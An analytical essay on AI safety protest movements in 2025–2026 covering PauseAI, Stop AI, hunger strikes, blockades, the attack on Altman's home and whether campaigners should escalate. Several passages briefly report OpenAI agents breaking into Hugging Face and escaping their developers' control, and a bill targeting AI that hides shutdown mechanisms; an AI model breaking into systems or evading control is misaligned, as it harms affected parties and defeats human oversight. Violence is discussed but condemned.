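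Opinion on the pace of AI hardly changed. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast in early May, and the same share of registered voters thought so in October. Quinnipiac's figures on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's lives also changed little after March. As with nuclear weapons in 1983, most people were already worried. The event may have made AI more salient, but none of these polls included the same question about priorities before and after it.

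The parties did move apart. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October the figures were 82% and 59%. The first poll covered all adults and the second covered only registered voters, which may account for part of the change. Politicians probably account for more of it. In September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China, and Hendrix notes that Democrats used his resistance to regulation against him in the midterm campaign. An event can therefore make an issue more partisan without increasing overall support for limits.

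Some officials did respond. АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), a Russian news report from 24 July, describes a bipartisan American bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or restrict AI systems that escaped control. The conditions include at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in economic damage, or a model's attempts to hide its shutdown mechanisms. Legislators could hardly have drafted the bill from nothing in the few days since the break-in became public, so the incident more likely drew attention to an existing idea. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

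### Can alarm do harm?

Some critics fear that warnings of catastrophe make people give up. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes 1953 research by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, which found that frightened audiences might stop paying attention, turn on the speaker or play down the threat. However, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired. Public support for AI safety standards also suggests that fatalism is not widespread, since people who thought disaster was inevitable would have little reason to support them. The greater risk is that people support a rule but do nothing because they doubt the government can make it work. Yudkowsky and Soares try to reduce a similar doubt by asking readers to pledge to march in Washington only if 100,000 people make the same pledge.

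Alarm can also discredit the people who raise it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and opponents of environmental limits still cite his mistake. False alarms can also endanger people. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A forecast without a date, such as the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is harder to disprove, but it gives politicians less reason to act this year. Successful prevention can also discredit a warning. Programmers fixed much of the world's software before the year 2000, and many people then concluded that the "millennium bug" had never been dangerous.

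Another objection is that AI companies benefit from warnings about their own products, because calling AI powerful enough to end the world makes it sound worth buying. Some company leaders warn about AI while selling it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development in September 2026. The warnings have not made the public trust these leaders. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them. Investors and business customers may react differently, and a company could use public fear to argue for rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Campaigners can guard against this by asking for measures that would constrain the largest companies, such as independent inspectors with the power to delay a product.

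## What have AI protesters tried, and what followed?

Since 2023, people who want limits on AI have marched, blocked office doors and gone on hunger strike. They have attracted news coverage, and their largest crowds have grown from a few dozen people to several hundred. But no company or government appears to have limited AI because of these protests. Opponents of data centres have stopped some projects, mostly by lawful means and where officials had to approve construction.

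### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, an idea it took from an open letter the Future of Life Institute published that March. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and has since grown into a network of local chapters. Its protests have mostly been small gatherings outside AI companies' offices, and its code of conduct requires volunteers to obey the law.

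Two early PauseAI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) and on anything more capable.

Stop AI is therefore a radical flank in both tactics and aims. It has also been openly hostile to more moderate campaigners. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes how a Stop AI protester took the stage at a conference for effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety research, and insulted the speaker and the audience. This hostility might help the public tell the groups apart, but their similar names and shared history make that harder.

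### Chained doors at OpenAI

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. They wanted the company shut down and artificial general intelligence permanently banned, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. OpenAI called the police, who said the protesters could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and police arrested three of them.

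The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, the public broadcaster KQED reported, so it can't have disrupted much of OpenAI's work. Agreeing to the demand would have ended the company. Under Luders's theory of concessions, a target holds out when it loses little from the disruption and would lose a lot by conceding.

The protesters did better at turning their prosecution into publicity. In November 2025 a member of their defence team walked on stage during a public talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena ordering him to testify at their trial. The stunt made national headlines, but a judge cancelled the subpoena the next month. When the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, began in 2026, about 20 Stop AI members held a press conference outside City Hall. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after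 blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that no other news outlet came.

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The Greenpeace activists who cut down GM maize at Lyng had won an acquittal with a similar argument. In June 2026 the San Francisco jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*). The district attorney said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Two verdicts are far too little evidence that Americans tolerate such actions less than the British do, especially as the laws differ.

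Khan (2026) reports in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* that the judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she was expected to serve seven. She may be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. The sentence was much lighter than the years in prison that British judges gave Just Stop Oil activists. It also brought her more attention than the opening of the trial had. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn spoke from jail about extinction, surveillance, war and lost jobs. This gave her a national audience, but it came 18 months after the blockade, and she didn't mention a specific rule that listeners could support.

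### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. He wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten human existence and call for an end to its development. Within days Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started his own strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Three men were on hunger strike that month, according to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

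Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, when he said his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei had not replied. Farahn Morgan (2026) reports in the magazine UnHerd that Google DeepMind did not respond publicly either, although Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes.

Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk to the London strikers, according to Dazed, while many more walked past looking at the floor. Supporters had hoped that a striker at the door would start arguments inside a company whose staff already worried about safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. Resignations, internal petitions or a policy change would be evidence, but employees had other reasons for all of these.

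The clearest result was recruitment. Reichstadter's strike inspired Trazzi's, and Trazzi went on to organise some of the largest AI protests in the United States. This one recruit shows how much a few committed people can matter in a small movement, an effect that surveys of the public would not detect.

Trazzi's group later pointed to another possible success. It had wanted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say he would pause development if every other company did the same, and in January 2026 he said he would be open to that. Given the timing, the group may have influenced him, but his remark didn't require Google to do anything, because no rival had agreed to stop. The group also complained that Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026.

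### Bigger marches, wider complaints

In late February 2026 PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. One of Pull the Plug's founders had also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, and the group makes a similar demand for legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. The marchers briefly held up traffic on a main road but did not blockade it.

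Speakers and marchers raised concerns about extinction, data centres' water use, artists' livelihoods and the power of technology companies. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the marchers its reporter asked had not been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the American military. The organisers had evidently reached people beyond the few who follow AI policy. Such a broad coalition makes it easier to draw a crowd, but officials may struggle to tell which rule would satisfy it.

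On 21 March, Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The group wanted each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if the other companies did too. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history, though reporters disagreed about its size.

| March | Reported size |
|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen |
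| London, late February 2026 | About 300 at its peak; 500 over the whole day, according to an organiser |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | "Dozens" in one report, nearly 200 in another |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | "Hundreds" |
| San Francisco, 19 November 2026 | More than 100 |

The March figures come from Futurism and Campbell (2026), *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. Hunter (2026), *Photos*, covered the July march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That march took place before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot explain the turnout.

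The crowds had clearly grown since the summer of 2025, but the counts are too rough to show a steady rise. They also don't show how many people were new, which is what matters for recruitment. All the crowds were tiny by the standards of other movements. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment with Belgian politicians, even the "small" demonstration had about 500 people.

Another protest was more closely connected to a company's decisions. In early March 2026, demonstrators gathered at OpenAI after it replaced Anthropic as the American military's main supplier of AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that OpenAI was negotiating more safeguards for its contract because its first attempt had not reassured the public. Those talks were already under way, so the demonstration can at most have added to a wider backlash. The safeguards also concerned how one customer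 could use the technology, a much smaller concession than a pause.

### The threat against OpenAI staff

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people".

Stop AI said Kirchner had assaulted one of its leaders in a dispute over money and had renounced nonviolence. Farahn Morgan reports that he had also objected to the group's plan to talk less about extinction. Stop AI warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous, expelled him and repeated its commitment to nonviolence. Members later said they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner then disappeared, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026.

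PauseAI's American organisation said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. But Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. The joint protest gave opponents a way to link the two groups, although PauseAI had rejected Kirchner's tactics from the start.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Fortune (2026) reported that he had a manifesto warning of human extinction. Two days later police arrested two other people after someone fired a gun near the property, but it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

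Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used their public online forums. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its server in two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Home Targeted with Molotov Cocktail, Suspect Arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI thanked the police for their quick response.

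Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, blames their message. She told Goldman that young and anxious followers can be radicalised by "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it is wrong to conflate groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks that ignoring peaceful critics can feed extremism.

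A single suspect can't settle this. Someone already inclined to violence may look for a group that shares his fears, and his forum posts would look much the same whether he was angry before he joined or became angry there. Weiss-Blatt's argument also doesn't show that blockades lead to violence, because it is about predictions of doom, which lawful groups, best-selling authors and company leaders all make.

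The damage to moderate campaigners is easier to see. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the firebombing. She said PauseAI was being "smeared". Some Stop AI members also began to worry about being linked to the attack. No one knows how many voters or officials came to distrust these groups as a result.

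### Anthropic's first day on the stock market

In August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied a Washington building that housed a new OpenAI lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them, Khan reports. The activists complained about jobs, water use and the AI industry's political influence. A political fund that supports the industry expected to spend $200 million on the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams (2026).

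Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock market listing ever. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested four for blocking the front doors. Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police released the four with tickets and court dates. One of them was Reichstadter, who still protests alongside Stop AI's members, although the group says it removed him in 2025.

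The protesters made a more specific demand than in 2025, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own more capable successor. Anthropic had said that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and had warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, joined the crowd, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

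KQED and Pho both put the arrests in their headlines, as the protest paradigm predicts, but they also reported the protesters' demand. British newspapers had often left out Just Stop Oil's demand. But two local reports are a small sample, and both journalists were at the scene. National reporters had the record-breaking share sale to cover, and many readers of that story may never have learned of the protest.

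In New York the same day, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq exchange's building in Times Square. This protest had different organisers. They feared that pension savers would lose money if AI shares collapsed, and they objected to military uses of Anthropic's technology (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*), but a ban on recursive self-improvement would address neither concern.

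The sale went ahead, and it is hard to tell whether either blockade worried investors, because a company on its first day of trading has no earlier share price for a comparison like King and Soule's.

### A hunger strike with eight ways to end it

Four days after the listing, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes the conditions.

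Four of Callender's eight conditions for leaving are limits or other steps by companies or governments. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could stop all AI research and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could ratify a treaty that halts AI development, or California or the federal government could use executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement. The other four would let Callender leave without a concession, for instance if his health fell below limits he had set or he decided his time was better spent elsewhere.

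The warning is the only concession Anthropic could make without giving up its business. Printing it on a product would still be awkward, even though the company has told investors something similar. The label would not limit the technology, since Anthropic could go on developing whatever it liked. Callender said he would take the same demand to OpenAI next. His intention to stop before he dies makes the strike safer but puts less pressure on Anthropic, which knows he intends to stop.

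Another protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. Callender was on the tenth day of his fast on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). He had said he could last 40 days or more.

### Data centres and the power to refuse

Opponents of data centres have an advantage over protesters outside AI companies, because a developer usually needs someone in authority to grant planning permission, water and a connection to the power grid.

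Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American data center projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

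These totals are better evidence of a trend than of what opposition achieved. A few very large projects can make up most of a dollar total, and developers often announce more than they can finance. As with the disputed fossil fuel projects, some data centre projects would have failed anyway, and developers may build a cancelled one in another county.

In Tucson, Arizona, residents packed public meetings in the summer of 2025 to oppose a large data centre called Project Blue. In August the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given the project access to city water. The vote came soon after the protests and met the protesters' demand, so the link is unusually clear. But the developer redesigned the project to use less water and pursued it outside the city limits.

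Other opponents have taken legal action. In New Mexico, community members sued their county over its approval of Project Jupiter, a huge data centre planned for OpenAI, and argued that officials had broken transparency laws. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026), a survey of resistance around the world, includes the case. It also describes a Japanese union that took IBM to a labour commission to make it disclose how it used AI to set pay. The union and IBM settled on terms that favoured the union.

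In all these cases an institution had to give an answer. Most of the tactics were lawful, so the cases are weak evidence that disruption works, but they suggest that campaigners gain more when they can reach someone with the power to refuse.

### Official moves in autumn 2026

Governments paid much more attention to AI that autumn. On 29 September, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

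Neither move is what protesters wanted. The accord does not pause anything, and the companies joined voluntarily. Burnham's proposal is a principle that other countries have yet to accept, and he indicated that it should come before a British law on AI. By Post and colleagues' definition of political will, officials had put the problem on the agenda but had not committed to a binding solution.

The November blockade and Callender's strike came after the accord, so they could not have caused it. Burnham spoke 11 days after the blockade, but a parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, and a prime minister does not usually design a plan for the G20 in under two weeks. Only the earlier marches and arrests, which were small, could have influenced either government much.

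Other causes look stronger. The Hugging Face break-in in July had shown that AI agents could escape their developers' control, and cyberattacks by people using AI rose sharply in the autumn. American politicians were also campaigning for the midterm elections. When Senator Bernie Sanders urged AI companies in August to pause development, he cited recent incidents and the risk of biological misuse, according to Khan. ControlAI, a group that lobbies but holds no demonstrations, had also persuaded members of the British parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

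AI companies also asked for some of this. Trazzi was responding to calls from Amodei and Altman for the government to help pace development when he announced a march to San Francisco's City Hall to demand that the mayor declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. Protest may still have made it easier for executives and politicians to speak up, but neither the terms of the accord nor the British proposal obviously reflects the protesters' demands.

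### What happened to public opinion?

Reports on AI protests give crowd sizes, arrests and quotations, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind. National polls are too imprecise to detect small shifts in opinion. Suppose that one in ten Americans heard about the blockade of Anthropic, and that it persuaded one in 20 of them to support a ban on recursive self-improvement. National support would rise by half a percentage point, far less than the margin of error of about three points in a typical poll. A backlash of the same size would be equally hard to detect. So the steady answers to poll questions about the pace of AI between May and October 2026 don't show that the protests had no effect.

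For now, arguments that AI protest helps or harms support for limits rely on analogy, mainly with climate protest. The analogy is probably closest for how people react to the protesters, since tactics such as blocking a door look much the same whatever the cause. It is weaker for policy support, because few Americans are likely to have a settled opinion on recursive self-improvement.

Researchers could test this with the events of November 2026. They could give some people a report of the arrests at Anthropic, others a report of the lawful march in July and a third group nothing about AI. They could then ask everyone about a ban on recursive self-improvement (the blockaders' own demand), independent safety standards (a milder rule) and PauseAI (a lawful ally). The answers would show which of these, if any, a blockade helps, and a second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

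## Should campaigners for limits on AI escalate?

Campaigners for limits on AI have good reason to seek more attention, but only a weak case for blocking AI companies' offices. Many people worry about AI but few treat it as a priority, so publicity could help. However, the movement is small, outsiders can hardly tell its lawful groups from its lawbreaking ones, and if one company gave in, its rivals could carry on. The case for a blockade would be stronger if legislators were about to vote on a specific rule.

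### Stop AI and Roger Hallam

One of Stop AI's organisers set out its strategy in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). Members would block OpenAI's gate, accept arrest and return after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, and the organiser hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to go on blocking doors. In a press release, the group said that a few people who did this repeatedly could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence. The organiser expected a blockade only to be a nuisance to OpenAI and to show worried people that they could act. Many other groups would then have to restrict the industry's data, labour and hardware.

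The legal part of the plan has failed so far, since a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn in June 2026. Even an acquittal would not have bound the next jury. The political part depends on how many people take part. Stop AI argues on its website that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate", according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). But Stop AI has so far attracted only small crowds.

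Stop AI borrows its approach from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Roger Hallam, who co-founded both, argues that it doesn't matter if onlookers can't stand the methods, as long as they support the cause. He thinks unpopular methods help with recruitment, because they put off passive sympathisers and attract people who will take risks. In his view, the authorities must then either ignore the group, which lets it grow, or overreact, which wins it sympathy. Hallam doubts that winning over the passive majority would change policy, because he thinks the political system is too weak or corrupt to act on its wishes.

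But the onlooker may have supported the cause before the protest, perhaps more strongly than afterwards, and the experiments with a control group have produced conflicting results on whether disruption helps. The authorities can also choose a response between ignoring protesters and a crackdown that would outrage many people, such as Kaufmyn's 14-day sentence.

### Holly Elmore's lawful movement

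Elmore told Goldman that she wants "democratic change through democratic means". Her group, PauseAI US, vets its volunteers and controls its message tightly. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes activists putting this approach into practice by training in lobbying, holding a protest and learning from local organisers who kept going back to their representatives.

*Explaining the Joke* summarises Elmore's wider argument that the public is receptive to warnings about AI, that advocacy helped to end slavery and win women the vote, and that insiders and outside campaigners need each other. Elmore also thinks fringe groups give moderates more room to work. She can therefore benefit from Stop AI without joining it, but only if the public can tell her group apart from Stop AI.

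### Critics of a popular movement

Some contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, think even lawful protest is a mistake. They argue that people increasingly associate activists with damaged paintings, blocked roads and dishonesty. PauseAI does none of these things, but its slogans and demonstrations resemble those of groups that do. Someone who first hears from a protester that AI could cause human extinction might dismiss the idea as fringe before any expert can explain it.

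One of the strongest critics admitted that this was an impression, not a finding. A PauseAI volunteer replied that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important. The research supports the volunteer more than the critic. German readers rated a lawful climate demonstration highly, and Belgian politicians responded well to large, united crowds. These findings are a reason to avoid disorder, but they don't count against orderly marches.

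Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has a different objection. Leicht thinks the AI safety community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. To draw a crowd, it would have to take up popular complaints about data centres or children's safety, and might end up dropping extinction. It would also link serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters", a phrase quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

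Insiders have achieved more than protesters so far. Transformer credits insiders with influencing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence without allies among organised voters. That is a good reason to build a broader movement, but those voters could lobby and march without using disruptive tactics.

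### Does believing in extinction imply violence?

Critics sometimes say that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would be attacking AI companies. They conclude that the believers are insincere, or that the belief is too dangerous to spread.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) responded to the firebombing of Sam Altman's home by arguing that violence would not prevent extinction. He argued that a ban has to apply everywhere because a superintelligence built in any country could kill people in every country. If one executive, researcher or company disappeared, rivals would buy the same chips and other researchers would find the missing ideas a few months later. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the same disaster, unlike stopping one coal plant, which leaves the world slightly cooler.

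Yudkowsky thinks only law can solve such a problem, because states can apply it everywhere and people can predict and avoid its penalties. He therefore supports a treaty that governments would enforce, as a last resort, by bombing an illegal data centre, but he condemns anyone who attacks a company on their own initiative. Both involve force, but most people distinguish the police from a vigilante. He adds that people who feared the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1940s worked for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

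*Taking political violence seriously* (2026) argues that this answer is incomplete because it covers only isolated attacks, leaving open the objection that a coordinated campaign would frighten researchers into stopping. The essay argues that such a campaign would be harder to organise than a worldwide ban because thousands of people would have to keep it secret. Supporters of a ban can work openly and build it up from smaller laws.

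Violence would also do political damage. *You can't trust violence* (2026) warns that violence would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and lead them to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that advocates can compete with companies and states in an argument but would quickly lose a physical fight.

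These arguments are mostly about what works, and a desperate person may not accept the prediction that violence will fail. The objection that murder is wrong does not depend on that prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, condemned the attacks as immoral and illegal as well as useless, which leaves less room for exceptions than calling them useless alone.

None of this answers Nirit Weiss-Blatt's charge that talk of doom can radicalise people even if it doesn't logically imply violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* makes the same case, citing statements by Sam Kirchner, who thought OpenAI would kill everyone and that this justified almost anything he did. But Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not led to the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably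 radicalised people.

Past violence against technologists has three common features, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point. The attackers thought a technology was doing concentrated harm, saw no official way to get redress, and could identify people to blame. If that pattern holds for AI, campaigners can reduce the risk of violence by showing that lawful pressure gets results and by not portraying individual executives as villains. Yudkowsky argues that leaders should ask their followers to stay peaceful, but that society can't stop discussing a serious danger just because someone unstable might be listening.

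### Five conditions for escalation

Disruption is most useful when many people are concerned about an issue but few think about it. AI fits that description, since most Americans worry about it but few voters rank it among their top priorities. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites. This combination of wide concern and low attention favours Stop AI. It is a problem for Leicht, because vague support did not protect the insiders' earlier gains.

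Party politics, however, is a reason not to escalate. Democrats and Republicans moved apart on the pace of AI during 2026, though majorities of both still thought it too fast. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement must avoid "at all costs" the polarisation that climate change suffered. Disruption could make that harder if left-wing groups lead it. *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026) reports that in November 2026 about a dozen members of climate and community groups occupied the lobby of Anthropic's New York office to protest against AI billionaires and the company's share sale. Republicans who heard about it might have decided that limits on AI were a left-wing cause. Elmore's approach, which welcomes supporters of both parties, is the best suited to avoiding polarisation.

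Campaigners can now state a demand in one sentence, such as that governments should ban AI systems from designing their own successors. Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) included the blockaders' version, "a ban on recursive self-improvement", in its opening summary, though many readers would need the term explained. This slightly favours escalation if the campaign keeps to one demand, because extra claims can hurt it. After Stop AI put the chance of extinction above 99% in a 2024 press release, a reader of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* warned that people would dismiss the group as cranks.

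AI companies are also easy to hold responsible. According to Gazetteer SF, Kaufmyn justified her blockade partly by citing Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". A company's office is therefore a better target than a motorway or a painting. But the company responsible for a danger may not be able to end it. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons for AI from the campaign against genetically modified crops, expects pressure on AI companies to fail because they care less about short-term profit than biotechnology companies did. This condition favours protest about AI companies, but a legislature or regulator may be the better place to hold it.

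The strongest reason not to escalate now is that moderates can't easily distance themselves from groups that do. PauseAI and Stop AI were already easy to confuse, and the moderates have now split. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* reports that the international PauseAI organisation has cut ties with Elmore's PauseAI US, partly because it objected to attacks on people's character. Newspaper readers now have to distinguish two organisations called PauseAI from each other and from Stop AI. Elmore told Goldman that the public will learn to tell AI groups apart as it hears more about the subject. She may be right, but a blockade before then risks harming all of them, as Leicht fears.

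### Deadlines, foreign rivals and employees

Activists often justify escalation by saying there is no time for anything slower. British abolitionists needed 20 years to get from their first national committee to a ban on the slave trade, and about 30 more to end slavery. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years can't wait that long. But a short deadline leaves less time to recover from a mistake. It also means current officials will make the important decisions, so their goodwill matters more, which strengthens the insiders' case. A campaigner unsure how much time is left has reason to avoid tactics that help only if the deadline is very close.

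International competition weakens any attempt to stop AI one company at a time. A blockade in San Francisco puts no pressure on a Chinese laboratory, and even a national ban could move the work abroad. Yudkowsky raised this problem with the supporters of a proposed American moratorium on data centres, who later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Protesters can likewise ask their government to negotiate a treaty or to combine a domestic limit with such an export ban. Politicians will find either demand harder to dismiss as unilateral surrender.

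AI companies also employ people who share some of the protesters' fears. They can resign, warn the public or publish research that campaigners can show to politicians. A blockade inconveniences these employees too, and personal condemnation may make them unwilling to help. When readers discussed PauseAI's split, some thought that safety researchers would not cooperate with a movement that wanted to put them on trial. Others replied that polite criticism is easy to ignore, and that a lasting ban may require people to see the work as shameful. Nobody has measured which approach changes more minds inside a company. Until someone does, a picket that leaves the entrance clear and lets staff stop to talk seems the safer choice.

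### A blockade, route by route

Suppose 30 people plan to block an AI company's doors for a morning to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They could instead hold a lawful rally outside. No vote on a ban is scheduled. The table compares the two options.

| Route | Expected gain | Expected loss | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Perhaps some support for AI rules in general | Some support for the ban itself | News reports that explain the danger well enough to outweigh annoyance |
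| Salience | More coverage, so more people think about AI | Coverage of arrests may crowd out the demand | A rally that gets as much coverage, for instance because a famous researcher speaks |
| Imposing costs | A few hours of disruption | Fines, legal bills and possibly jail | A smaller demand that the company can meet cheaply |
| Radical flank | Slightly more support for a lawful group | Blame for every group that opposes AI | Whether the public can tell the groups apart |
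| Recruitment | A few very committed activists | Cautious newcomers and sympathetic employees | Safe, lawful roles for people who can't risk arrest |

A blockade costs the company far too little to make it accept a ban. With invented figures, if 1,000 employees each lose three hours of work worth $200 an hour, a morning's blockade costs the company $600,000. If the ban would cost it $5 billion, giving in would be cheaper only after more than 8,000 such mornings. But if the protesters wanted an independent inspection costing $400,000, the company would save money by agreeing, provided that ended the blockade.

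The verdict therefore depends mostly on persuasion and salience, which may have opposite effects. In this example, whose figures are also invented, one million voters hear about the blockade. Beforehand, 500,000 of them favour the ban, 250,000 oppose it, and 2% of each side would vote on this issue alone. The blockade turns 20,000 supporters into opponents but raises the share who would vote on this issue alone to 3%.

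| Situation | Votes for the ban | Votes against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blockade | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Soon after the blockade | 14,400 | 8,100 | 6,300 |
| Later, if attention fades but the lost supporters don't return | 9,600 | 5,400 | 4,200 |

The blockade leaves the campaign better off if legislators decide soon afterwards, despite the loss of 20,000 supporters, but worse off if they decide a year later. Even in the short term, it reduces the campaign's lead unless the share of people who would vote on the issue reaches about 2.4%. If the blockade energises only opponents, so that 3% of them would vote on the issue while the share of supporters stays at 2%, the lead falls to 1,500.

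With no vote scheduled, the rally is the better choice for this group. The blockade could be better if a vote is due within weeks, the demand is clear, the lawful groups are visibly separate and the blockade attracts much more attention than a rally would. A person who expects only one chance to pass a ban should give more weight to the blockade's short-term advantage, but only if that chance is close. None of this supports violence, which would lose far more support, endanger people and leave every other AI company operating.
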